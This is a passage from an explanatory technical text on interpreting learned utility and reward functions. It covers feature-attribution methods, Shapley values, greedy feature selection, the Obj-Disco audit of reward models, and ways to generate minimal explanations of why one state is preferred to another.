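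Correlated features are one cause, and the shape of curve an algorithm tends to fit is another. A model that leaves out race, for example, can recover much of the same information from features correlated with it. In data on intensive-care patients, tree-based models found dips in the risk of death at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, which spline models were too smooth to show. Chang and colleagues think the dips are real, because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225, so a jump in a plot may come from the algorithm as well as from the data.

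These models classified people instead of comparing states, but training on comparisons has the same weakness because it is logistic regression on differences. A curve can describe its own model exactly, while another model with the same accuracy has a different curve. An easy precaution is to train several models with different algorithms and check which parts of the curves appear in all of them.

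### Extracting curves from an opaque model

If the model is an opaque network, one has to study it through its inputs and outputs. The table shows what each common method measures and how much credit it assigns to punctuality in the parcel example.

| Method | Question | Credit to x at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | How far does the score fall if x drops to 0? | 1 |
| Adding in order, x first | How far does the score rise if x goes from 0 to 1 while y is still 0? | 0 |
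| Additive surrogate | What is x's term in the sum that best imitates the model? | 1/4 |
| Partial dependence | How far above average would deliveries score if all of them were on time? | 1/4 |
| Accumulated local effects | What do small changes in x add up to, among deliveries that already have similar values of x? | 1/4 |
| Shapley value, starting from (0, 0) | What does x add on average, over every order of adding features? | 1/2 |
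| Shapley value, starting from the average delivery | The same, but with unknown features averaged over all deliveries | 3/8 |

Removing each feature separately gives each one 1 point of credit, for a total of 2 when the score is only 1. Adding them one at a time gives the right total, but the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, so the explanation depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

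A surrogate is a sum of curves g₁, …, gₙ and a constant c that minimises

Σ over states s of [u(s) − c − g₁(s₁) − … − gₙ(sₙ)]²

For the parcels, the best sum is −1/4 + x/2 + y/2. It gives (1, 1) a score of 3/4, the mixed cases 1/4 and (0, 0) −1/4. The last score is lower than any the model gives. The sum accounts for two thirds of the variance in u, and anyone who shows the curves should report that figure with them. Even a perfect fit on the log can mislead, as happened with the robot whose network ignores noise.

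*Partial dependence* takes every state in the log, overwrites one feature with a chosen value v, leaves the rest alone and averages the model's scores:

PDᵢ(v) = average over states s of u(s with feature i set to v)

If every parcel is late, the average score is 0. If every parcel is on time, it is 1/2, because half the parcels are undamaged. Subtracting the overall mean of 1/4 gives a centred curve of −1/4 for late and +1/4 for on time, and the curve for damage is the same. At (1, 1), the mean and the two centred effects add up to 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 is the interaction.

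Overwriting a feature can create impossible states. A delivery robot can't keep 2 m from a pedestrian in a corridor 1.5 m wide, but partial dependence will still use the network's score for that state, which is unlike anything in its training data. Chang and colleagues cite Hooker and Mentch, who found partial dependence particularly misleading when features depend strongly on each other.

*Accumulated local effects* avoid the problem by making only small changes. One cuts the feature's range into narrow bins. For each bin, one takes only the states that fall inside it and moves the feature from the bottom edge to the top:

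ALEᵢ(v) = Σ over bins k up to v of the average, over states s in bin k, of [u(s with i at the top of k) − u(s with i at the bottom of k)]

Adding a constant then centres the curve. The parcel example has a single bin, from late to on time. Crossing it adds 1 for undamaged parcels and 0 for damaged ones, an average of 1/2, so the centred curve is the same as before.

The two methods differ when features are correlated. Suppose x and y can take any value from 0 to 1, the utility is still xy, and x always equals y in the log. The partial dependence of x is the straight line v/2, because the method averages over all values of y, whose mean is 1/2, whatever x is. The accumulated local effect of x is v²/2, because a small change in x has more effect when y is large, and y is large whenever x is. The accumulated curves for x and y add up to v², which is the model's exact score on every state that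 occurs, while the partial dependence curves add up to v, which differs from that score by more than a constant.

### Shapley values

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. To apply them to a model, one treats the features as players and defines v(S) as the model's score when only the features in the set S are known. With d features, the share of feature i is

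φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The fraction in front is the proportion of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore averages what i adds to the score over every order. The features' shares add up to the model's score minus v(∅), the score when no features are known.

For the parcels, suppose "unknown" means 0. Punctuality adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is 1/2. If "unknown" instead means an average over all parcels, the score is 1/4 with nothing known, 1/2 with one feature known to be 1, and 1 with both known to be 1. Punctuality then adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its share is 3/8.

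Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution. They list three common definitions, in which an unknown feature takes its value from a single reference state, from states drawn from the whole log, or only from logged states that match the known features. The whole-log version is usually called *interventional* and the matching version *conditional*.

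The choice matters for the robot whose network gives 6 points for 2 m of clearance and ignores noise. Its log contains only quiet deliveries at 2 m and loud ones at 0.5 m. If these are equally common, this part of the score averages 3. For a quiet delivery at 2 m, the interventional version gives clearance 3 points and noise 0. In the conditional version, knowing that the robot was quiet implies that it kept 2 m away, so either feature alone raises the expected score from 3 to 6. Each therefore gets 1.5 points, which gives noise half the credit even though the network ignores it. Researchers disagree about which version is better in general, partly because the interventional one scores unrealistic combinations of features. But a method that credits an ignored feature seems unsuitable for finding out what a utility function depends on.

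Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, showed that interventional Shapley values recover an additive model's curves exactly, each shifted to average 0, even when the features are correlated. Conditional Shapley values do so only if the features are independent. For the additive delivery robot, subtracting B's interventional values from A's therefore gives the same four contributions as reading the curves directly. When Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the values for a trained additive model using Kernel SHAP, the standard approximation, those for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on its curve.

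If the model contains interactions, Shapley values divide each one equally among the features involved. The 3/8 above is therefore the centred partial dependence of 1/4 plus half of the 1/4 interaction. A feature also no longer has a single curve. Punctuality gets 3/8 when the parcel is undamaged but only 1/8 when it is damaged, so a plot of its Shapley values has two points above "on time". This vertical spread is a useful sign of interactions. The explanation of a single prediction doesn't show them, and a feature can even score 0 because its interactions cancel.

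Bordt and von Luxburg's remedy is to report interactions separately, up to whatever size the reader can handle. Doing this exactly requires v for every possible set of features, which means 16 sets for four features and more than a billion for thirty. Estimates of v also contain sampling error. In their tests with a reasonable number of samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way one, not measure it.

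### Shapley values for comparisons

Shapley values normally explain one score, whereas a preference concerns two states. Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, adapted them in a method called Pref-SHAP. The obvious approach would treat the features of both states as one long list, but then clearance would get two separate values, and swapping the order of the states could change the explanation. Pref-SHAP reveals or hides each feature in both states at once:

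v(S) = average of g(A, B) over states A and B that match the two compared states on the features in S

Here g(A, B) is the strength of the preference for A over B. Swapping the states just reverses every sign.

If g is a difference in utilities, this gives the same answer as computing Shapley values for each state and subtracting. Pref-SHAP becomes more useful when preferences form cycles, which no utility function can represent. Hu and colleagues simulated 40,000 contests between items from three groups, with a different feature deciding the winner for each pair of groups. For contests between the first two groups, Pref-SHAP identified the right feature, but Shapley values computed from a fitted utility did not. The underlying models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method. The general preference model reached an AUC of 0.98 and the utility model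 only 0.71, so the Shapley values may have accurately explained a utility model that had learned the wrong thing. The same problem affects their result on 60,000 Pokémon battles, where only Pref-SHAP showed the importance of speed, though the gap in AUC was much smaller (0.86 against 0.82).

When features interact, averaging can give credit to a feature that is the same in both options. An on-time, undamaged parcel beats an on-time, damaged one by a margin of 1, and averaging over all parcels attributes 3/4 of that margin to damage and 1/4 to punctuality. The arithmetic is right, because damage matters only when the parcel is on time, but a reader who sees "punctuality: +1/4" will reasonably assume that one parcel was more punctual than the other. Using the rejected state as the reference gives damage 1 and punctuality 0, because changing a feature to a value it already has never changes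 the score. That reference is probably more sensible for explaining a single comparison.

### A curve for the value of lives

Extracted curves attract more attention when the model is a chatbot and the feature is a number of human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". They put each pair in both orders and usually sampled ten answers per prompt. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with its own variance σ²:

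P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of 1 gives a probability of 0.84 if both variances are 0.5, but only 0.69 if both are 2.

At this stage there is no curve, because saving 10 people and saving 100 people from the same country are separate outcomes with separate means. The curve comes from a second fit, for each country X and number of lives N:

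U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Under this formula, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. Mazeika and colleagues report that the formula often fits very well, and they dropped cases where the mean squared error exceeded 0.05. They calculated exchange rates by finding quantities with equal utility. If two countries have the same slope a and intercepts b_X and b_Y, one life in country Y is worth exp((b_Y − b_X)/a) lives in country X. They concluded that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan.

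Such rates are very sensitive to the fit. If the slope were 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between the two curves would give a rate of 10 to 1, and half that gap would give about 3 to 1, though the ranking of countries would stay the same.

A more basic objection is that the model could not decline to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries appeared, much as in the original study. They conclude that such answers largely result from the format. They averaged ratings instead of fitting logarithmic curves, so they didn't recompute the exchange rates.

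Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer, because forced choices can record indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it replied "A" whichever option came first, which averages to an even split. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Across many models, treating "always A" as indifference made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. So if GPT-4o had no preference between countries, the method should have given them equal utilities. Mazeika and colleagues also note that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright, in which case its neutral answers could reflect what it has learned to say about equality.

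That supports the existence of a leaning, but not the exchange rate. A slight tendency that appears only when a tie is impossible is weak evidence that a model would sacrifice ten people for one. The prompt also presents the options as observations about the world, and the model has to choose which implied state it prefers. A model could take this as choosing the better news, and news that ten people were saved from a terminal illness also implies that ten people had one. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages and various rewordings. But an exchange rate can change a lot even when the correlation over many outcomes is high, because the rate depends exponentially on small gaps in utility.

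They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The curves therefore apply to more than choices between "A" and "B", but these questions didn't test decisions with consequences.

Later studies have strengthened both sides. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 language models for their preferences and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models chose one of these two options between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) returned to pairwise choices with seven newer models and fitted utilities for religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found was not limited to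 older models. But the study also reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. The fitted curves predict a model's answers to further forced choices well, but they are much weaker evidence of how many lives it would trade.

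## How are features ranked by importance, and when does a greedy ranking mislead?

A learned utility may depend on thirty features, and few people will read thirty curves, so an explanation usually ranks the features and shows only the top few. But "importance" has several reasonable definitions, and which feature ranks first can depend on the definition used, even when the utility is additive and all its curves are known.

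### Four ways to rank the same curves

We can measure a feature's importance in three ways, using the delivery robot's four curves and a log in which the features vary independently. Each measure is based on the feature's contribution to the difference in score between two deliveries picked at random from the log. The *range* of a feature's curve is the largest contribution the feature can make. The *average size* is the mean contribution, ignoring signs. To compute *permutation importance*, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, we shuffle one feature's values among the deliveries and measure how far the model's scores move. Shuffling gives each delivery another delivery's value, so the mean squared change in score equals the mean squared contribution.

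| Feature | Values in the log | Range | Average size | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 min (95%), 30 min (5%) | 5 | 0.48 | 2.38 |
| Clearance | 2 m (90%), 0.5 m (10%) | 4 | 0.72 | 2.88 |
| Noise | quiet (50%), loud (50%) | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Battery left | 60% (50%), 40% (50%) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Time has the largest range, noise the largest average size and clearance the largest permutation importance. A slow delivery loses 5 points, but fewer than one in ten random pairs of deliveries differ in time. Half of the pairs differ in noise, though only by 2 points. Permutation importance ranks clearance first because squaring gives extra weight to large contributions. The average size is the right measure for a customer who wants to know what usually decides between two deliveries. The range is more useful to someone checking the utility before a policy trains on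 it, because the policy may often produce states that are rare in the log.

A *greedy ranking* instead builds a surrogate one feature at a time:

1. Start with an empty list and predict the same score for every state.
2. For each feature that isn't on the list, fit a sum of curves that uses it together with the features already listed.
3. Add the feature whose fit has the smallest error, and keep the refitted curves.
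4. Repeat until the best remaining feature reduces the error by less than some threshold, or the list reaches a set length.

The error can be the squared difference from the model's utilities, or the cross-entropy loss in predicting its choices. With squared error, one usually reports R², the share of the variance in the utility that the fitted sum explains. On this log, the algorithm adds clearance first, for an R² of 0.37. Adding time raises R² to 0.68, then noise raises it to 0.94 and battery to 1. This order matches permutation importance because, when features are independent, both depend only on how much each curve varies over the log.

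### Features that overlap

The two methods give different results when features are correlated, because shuffling, like partial dependence, creates combinations that never occur. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) demonstrates this problem using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The training points lay along a diagonal, but shuffling one feature scattered them over the whole square. For a point far from the diagonal, a tree bases its prediction on training examples that may be distant in both features. Shuffling can therefore change the prediction a lot and make a feature with no bearing on the outcome look important. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricted shuffles that keep the new points close to the data, and reports that these are much better at identifying the variables that generated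 the outcomes.

That goal is slightly different from explaining a model. The forest responds to the irrelevant feature away from the diagonal, so the high importance accurately describes the forest but not the data. Whether this matters for a learned utility depends on whether a policy could reach states away from the diagonal.

Greedy selection handles duplicate features well. Suppose the log records each trip in both minutes and seconds. A method that scores every feature at once may rank both near the top, and enough copies could fill the whole list. In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) prove that this can happen with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. They fix the top features at their real values and run the method again. The copies then score zero, which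 leaves room for other features. They note that this suits someone who wants a short list, but not someone who wants equal credit for all the copies. The model may still use seconds even if a greedy list includes only minutes.

### What the greedy algorithm guarantees

Choosing the best 10 features out of 100 by brute force would mean fitting about 17 trillion models. The greedy algorithm fits 955. It can miss the best list, but there is a limit to how badly it can do if features have diminishing returns. Write R(S) for the R² of the best fit that uses the features in S. R is *submodular* if, for every set S and any two other features i and j,

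R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S) ≥ R(S ∪ {i, j}) − R(S ∪ {j})

If already having one feature never makes another more useful, a 1978 theorem guarantees that a greedy list of k features reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest R² that any k features can reach.

R² often breaks this condition. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, therefore measured how badly it does so, using the *submodularity ratio*:

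γ = min over L and S of ( Σ over i in S of [R(L ∪ {i}) − R(L)] ) / [R(L ∪ S) − R(L)]

Here L is any part of the greedy list, possibly empty, and S is any set of up to k features outside L. The ratio compares what the features in S add separately with what they add together. Das and Kempe proved that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best R². They also found that it often does very well in practice, even with strongly correlated features.

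Their theorem covers linear regression. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) extends it to many other measures of fit, including the likelihood used in logistic regression. The theorem therefore also applies to Bradley–Terry choices, if the likelihood is neither too flat nor too sharply curved as the weights change.

These theorems are about how well the list predicts. They don't promise that the listed features are the ones the model uses.

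### A first choice that the model never uses

Suppose an opaque network computes u = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is clearance and x₂ is quietness. The two are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The log also contains x₃, a bystander's rating of how considerate the robot was, which equals u plus noise with variance 0.5. The network never receives this rating.

For one feature, R² is the squared covariance with u divided by the product of the two variances. The rating has a covariance of 2 with u and a variance of 2.5, so its R² is 4/(2 × 2.5) = 0.80. Clearance and quietness each get 1/(2 × 1) = 0.50. The greedy algorithm therefore begins with the rating:

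| Step | Feature added | R² | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rating (x₃) | 0.80 | 0.8x₃ |
| 2 | clearance (x₁) | 0.83 | 0.67x₃ + 0.33x₁ |
| 3 | quietness (x₂) | 1.00 | x₁ + x₂ |

Clearance and quietness tie at step 2, so the algorithm could add either. With two features it reaches an R² of 0.83, although clearance and quietness together would have given 1.00. If the search stops when a feature adds less than 0.05, it ends after step 1. The explanation is then a single feature that the network never uses, yet it has a respectable R² of 0.80. If the robot started handing out sweets, the bystanders' ratings and the surrogate's scores would rise, but the network's scores would stay the same.

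Diminishing returns fail here because, once the rating is on the list, clearance and quietness each add only 0.033 to R² separately but add 0.20 together. The submodularity ratio is therefore 0.067/0.20, or 1/3, and the theorem guarantees only 28% of the best R². The algorithm reaches 83%, far above the guarantee, but still ranks the features wrongly.

Refitting at the third step reveals the mistake by reducing the rating's weight to zero. A published greedy ranking should therefore include the final weights as well as the order of selection. But a purely forward search can't remove the rating from the list. Zhang (2008), in *Adaptive Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithm for Sparse Learning with Linear Models*, showed that neither adding features one by one nor deleting them one by one is adequate for finding the true ones, and combined the two. *Sparse Identification of Truncation Errors* (2019)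 describes the deletion rule, which drops a feature if this raises the error by less than half as much as the last addition lowered it. After step 3, dropping the rating doesn't raise the error, so the rule removes it. The rule can't help if the search stops after one or two features.

Some early mistakes are worse because they can lead to more mistakes. *Matching pursuit*, a close relative of greedy selection, adds the feature that correlates most with the *residual*, the part of the output that the current fit leaves unexplained. *Compressed Sensing Signal Recovery via Forward-Backward Pursuit* (2012) gives an example in which the signal is made of two frequencies. The algorithm first picked a wrong frequency, then kept adding other wrong ones to compensate, and never found the right pair.

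Greedy selection is only part of the problem with the rating. The surrogate's features are also chosen only for how well they correlate with the network's output, without changing the network's inputs. Axiotis and colleagues also consider a version that does change the inputs. It keeps the trained model fixed, sets unlisted features to a baseline, and adds whichever feature best restores the model's performance. This version would choose clearance and quietness, because revealing the rating to the network would change nothing. Shuffling the ratings also changes the network's inputs, and would give the ratings an importance of zero.

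However, hiding or shuffling features works only on those the model takes as inputs. A reward model that scores raw text has no "politeness" input to hide or shuffle. One can measure how polite each response is and check how well politeness predicts the score, but politeness could be a proxy for something else the model uses, like the bystander's rating.

### Obj-Disco: a greedy search over plain-language objectives

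In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) use matching pursuit to explain the rewards that chatbots are trained on. Their program, Obj-Disco, doesn't need a list of features in advance. Each feature is a short phrase, called an objective, such as "increase response length and verbosity". A language model scores a response on each phrase, using a rubric and examples. The explanation is a weighted sum of a few of these scores that approximates the reward.

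The program works from checkpoints, copies of the chatbot that its developers saved at several points during training. In each round it does the following:

1. It draws 100 prompts and keeps the 25 on which the current sum predicts the reward worst.
2. It shows a second language model, the proposer, how the chatbot's answers to these prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next. The proposer also sees the objectives found so far, and suggests new ones.
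3. It refits the sum with each suggestion and keeps the one that most reduces the error. The fit uses the earlier checkpoints, and the error comes from the last one.
4. It accepts the objective only if people could apply it consistently and if the chatbot's average score on it follows a predictable trend over training.

The search ends when the list reaches a length that the user chose.

Both acceptance tests are weaker than they sound. The test of whether people could apply an objective compares the scoring model's scores with the average from two language models, not with people's scores, and by default one of those two models is the scoring model itself. When Chen and colleagues asked 15 people to score responses, the correlation with the model's scores was 0.497. The trend test tries a straight line and three kinds of flattening curve, and allows a mean squared error of up to 0.12. On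 a scale from 0 to 1, a curve that was off by 0.34 at every checkpoint would pass.

To test whether the program recovers known objectives, the researchers built rewards from three equally weighted phrases. For chat, these were thoroughness, ethics and clarity. When they asked for five objectives, the first three closely matched the true ones: more complete and detailed responses, fewer inappropriate or harmful suggestions, and clearer explanations. The other two, empathy and personalised follow-up questions, were not in the reward. Because the program kept adding objectives after it had found the true ones, the researchers advise stopping once the error levels off. This was a fairly easy test, because the true reward was a sum of phrases scored by a language model. A real reward model might depend on something that no short phrase describes.

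### What does it mean to capture 90% of a reward?

The headline result is that Obj-Disco captures over 90% of reward behaviour, both for the artificial rewards and for popular open-source reward models. To measure this, Chen and colleagues trained a new chatbot on the discovered objectives and looked at how much of the original reward it earned:

Model-Fit = (average original reward of the chatbot trained on the discovered objectives) / (average original reward of the chatbot trained on the original reward)

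Simpler methods did less well. Asking a language model for all the objectives at once sometimes came close, but its results varied more.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace an opaque reward with a readable one, since the chatbot trained on the replacement scored nearly as well on the original reward. It is much weaker evidence about how the original reward works. The ratio includes whatever the chatbot could already do before training. If its average reward was 8 before training, and training on the original reward raised that to 10, training on a list of objectives that left the average at 8 would still score 80%. The ratio also depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point, so adding 100 to every score would turn the 80% into 98%.

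Proxies can score well too. In the example with the bystander's rating, suppose all the quantities follow normal distributions and someone picks the top tenth of deliveries by rating. The average utility of those deliveries is 89% of the average for the top tenth by utility, so a feature that the network never reads would score close to 90% on a similar measure.

Chen and colleagues also ran a study with people, which they describe as a test of causality. Sixteen participants made 480 judgments, each time reading a response from the original trained chatbot and choosing the most similar of four others. They chose the response from the chatbot trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% and 16.7% for chatbots trained on objectives from two simpler methods, and 20.6% for the untrained model. Guessing would give 25%. Training on Obj-Disco's objectives therefore produced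 behaviour somewhat closer to the original, though participants chose a different response almost two times in three. The study doesn't establish that the reward model responds to these objectives, because two rewards can produce similar behaviour for different reasons.

Obj-Disco illustrates each objective with a few prompts and the chatbot's changing answers. It chooses these examples greedily too, but here the 63% guarantee holds because the formula for scoring a set of examples builds in diminishing returns. People found the objectives hard to recognise from the examples. In a test with 20 participants and four possible descriptions, they matched the examples to the right objective 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for randomly chosen examples.

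### Finding an objective that nobody wanted

The best argument for Obj-Disco is a case study of a small open-source reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot on it, using prompts from a data set about harmlessness, and ran the program 34 times. In 58.8% of the runs, it found at least one objective that a language-model judge classed as misaligned. One run produced this list:

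| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice responses | 0.35 |
| Increase response length and verbosity | 0.27 |
| Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 |

The alarming objective has the smallest weight, so an explanation that showed only the top two objectives would have left it out. Chen and colleagues also read some of the final chatbot's responses to confirm the misaligned behaviour.

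Asking for all the objectives at once never found a misaligned one. Drawing prompts at random, instead of choosing the ones that the current sum explains worst, lowered the rate of finding one to 32.4%, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). A version that chose from 15 prewritten objectives reached 44.1%, which is not clearly worse than the full method, so much of the benefit may come from having many candidates.

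A single run still misses the problem about 41% of the time, and different runs give different lists. One list even included "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities". Someone auditing a reward model should therefore run the program several times. If the runs were independent, all five of five runs would miss the problem in only about one audit in 84, though more runs also raise the chance of a false alarm.

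In a follow-up, they replaced an objective about giving more detail on illegal activities with one that discouraged harmful advice, then retrained the chatbot on the new list. They found nothing misaligned in ten further runs. At the earlier detection rate, ten misses in a row would be very unlikely, so the behaviour had probably changed. But the new reward explicitly penalised harmful advice, which could have removed the behaviour whatever had caused it. The experiment is good evidence that a readable reward is easy to repair, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right.

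### Explaining the data instead of the model

Researchers can also look for important features directly in the human choices, before any reward model learns from them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* for seven data sets in which people compared chatbot responses. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each difference from a few reusable features. It had 32 features per data set, with about four active for a typical pair.

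A language model described each feature in words after seeing five pairs in which the feature was strong. A language model then applied each description to other pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if the answers correlated with the feature. They used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

These few features predict people's choices surprisingly well, with an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. Their gain over guessing is about two thirds of the reward model's and 84% of that from the full embeddings. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal in the embeddings. In one data set where people had explained their choices, 60.4% of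 the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, against 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

The ranking comes from testing the features separately, so correlated features can each be credited with the same effect, and Movva and colleagues warn that they can't be sure any feature causes people's choices. In one data set, for example, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, even where it is relevant.

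An average effect can also hide disagreement. In the same data set, annotators generally disliked paragraphs where a bulleted list was possible, but an estimated 18% preferred them.

On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. This refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one chatbot had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had complied. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the feature and switched which response counted as the winner. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe response in 8.9% of the safety questions on a standard benchmark, where guessing would give 25%. When trained on the switched data, it chose the safe response in 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other subjects.

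This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the data and the trained model changed with it. It confirms that those 1,000 choices affect safety, but not that the reward model represents refusal as a separate feature. The method explains what people preferred in a data set, and two reward models could learn different things from the same data, just as the equally accurate additive models had different curves. To explain a particular reward model, one could run the same regression on its choices instead of the annotators'. The result would be a surrogate for that model, and any feature in the surrogate could be a proxy.

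## What can a system say about why it prefers one state to another?

A ranking of features describes the utility over a whole log, but someone who asks why delivery A beat delivery B wants an answer about those two deliveries. The delivery robot could list the contributions of its four features. For a utility with thirty features, a full list would be too long, and decision analysts were working on how to shorten such explanations long before anyone trained reward models.

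### Choosing which reasons to mention

*Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (Klein, 1987) proposed a program to explain the choices of an additive utility in English. The main example is a computer whose print queue is filling up because a huge file is waiting for a disabled printer. An operator could send the file back to its owner's disk or print it on a faster machine that uses expensive paper. Sending the file to disk has the higher utility. It gains 0.12 on material cost and 0.08 on the time needed to clear the queue, but loses 0.15 on how long the owner has to wait.

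If the operator asks why, the program adds up the advantages, starting with the largest, and stops once the total outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Cost alone isn't enough, but cost and clearing time add up to 0.20, so the program's answer is that the disk is better "primarily because" of these two. Klein calls any remaining advantages "icing on the cake". If the operator asks why the program didn't choose a particular alternative, the answer also includes the main disadvantages.

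The program would choose words such as "slightly" and "much" from the gap between the two options on a feature's curve, before multiplying by the feature's weight. This can mislead. Deliveries A and B lie at opposite ends of both the clearance and battery curves, so the program would call A "much better" on both, even though clearance counts for four times as much.

Klein developed the approach further with a colleague in *A Framework for Explaining Decision-Theoretic Advice* (Klein and Shortliffe, 1994). Carenini and Moore (2000), in *A Strategy for Generating Evaluative Arguments*, took a different selection rule from Klein's later work and used it in an assistant that describes houses to buyers. The rule scores each feature by its *compellingness*:

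compellingness of feature i = wᵢ [vᵢ(A) − vᵢ(B)]

Here vᵢ and wᵢ are the feature's curve and weight in canonical form, so compellingness is a rescaled contribution. A feature is worth mentioning if the size of its compellingness exceeds the average size by more than k standard deviations, where the user sets k.

The robot's contributions have sizes 5, 4, 2 and 1, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.58. If k is 0, the rule selects time and clearance. Together, those two reasons favour B by one point, so a reader given only them would expect B to win. If k is 1, the rule selects only time, the one reason against the robot's choice. Klein's earlier rule avoids this problem because it keeps adding advantages until they outweigh the disadvantages.

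Carenini and Moore also decide the order of the reasons, following textbooks on argument. The strongest supporting reason goes first and the second strongest goes last. The strongest counterarguments go in the middle of their own list, where they should have the least effect. The strategy is meant to be honest, arguing for exactly the rating that the reader's own utility gives, but they point out that a program could argue for a higher rating by inflating the supporting evidence and hiding the counterarguments. Carenini and Moore returned to this subject in *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments* (2006), motivated by the spread of online advisers. In their setting the utility belongs to the reader, who may well want a persuasive summary of it. But someone inspecting a robot's learned utility wants to find its faults, which the same ordering would make easier to miss.

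Labreuche's *A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model* (2011) criticises earlier methods for giving no formal justification of the reasons they select, and sets out a framework to supply one. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015) explain an additive preference with a sequence of *preference swaps*, simpler comparisons that lead from one option to the other. For the robot, such a sequence could be:

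1. Start with A and shorten the trip from 30 minutes to 20, but pass people at 0.5 m instead of 2 m. The score falls from 2 to 1.
2. Shorten the trip again to 10 minutes, but run loudly. The score stays at 1.
3. Finish with 40% charge instead of 60%. The score falls to 0, and the delivery is now B.

No step improves the delivery, so A must beat B. Each step involves at most two features, and a person can accept or reject it without seeing any numbers. The drawback is that the explanation can be long, since Belahcene and colleagues show that the number of steps has no upper limit in general, though it has one when each feature has only two reference levels.

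### The smallest set of reasons that settles the matter

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, combine Klein's stopping rule with a matching rule for disadvantages. They start from the full list of contributions, which they call a *reward difference explanation*. For two states with an additive utility, it consists of one number per feature:

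Δᵢ = fᵢ(Aᵢ) − fᵢ(Bᵢ)

They then cut the list down to a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which has a positive part and a negative part. First add up the sizes of all the disadvantages:

d = Σ |Δᵢ| over features with Δᵢ < 0

The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of features whose contributions add up to more than d. If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest total wins. The negative part has to show why every feature in MSX⁺ is needed. Let e be the total for MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

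e = (Σ of Δᵢ over MSX⁺) − (smallest Δᵢ in MSX⁺)

MSX⁻ is then the smallest set of disadvantages whose sizes add up to more than e.

When the robot compares A with B, the contributions are −5 for time, +4 for clearance, +2 for noise and +1 for battery. The disadvantage d is 5. Clearance alone doesn't exceed it, but clearance and noise together come to 6, so they form MSX⁺ and the battery drops out. Without noise, the advantage would be only 4. Time outweighs that by itself, so time is the critical disadvantage and the only member of MSX⁻. The robot could therefore say:

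"The slower delivery scored higher because it kept 2 m from pedestrians instead of 0.5 m and ran quietly instead of loudly. Its extra 20 minutes outweighed either advantage alone, but not both together."

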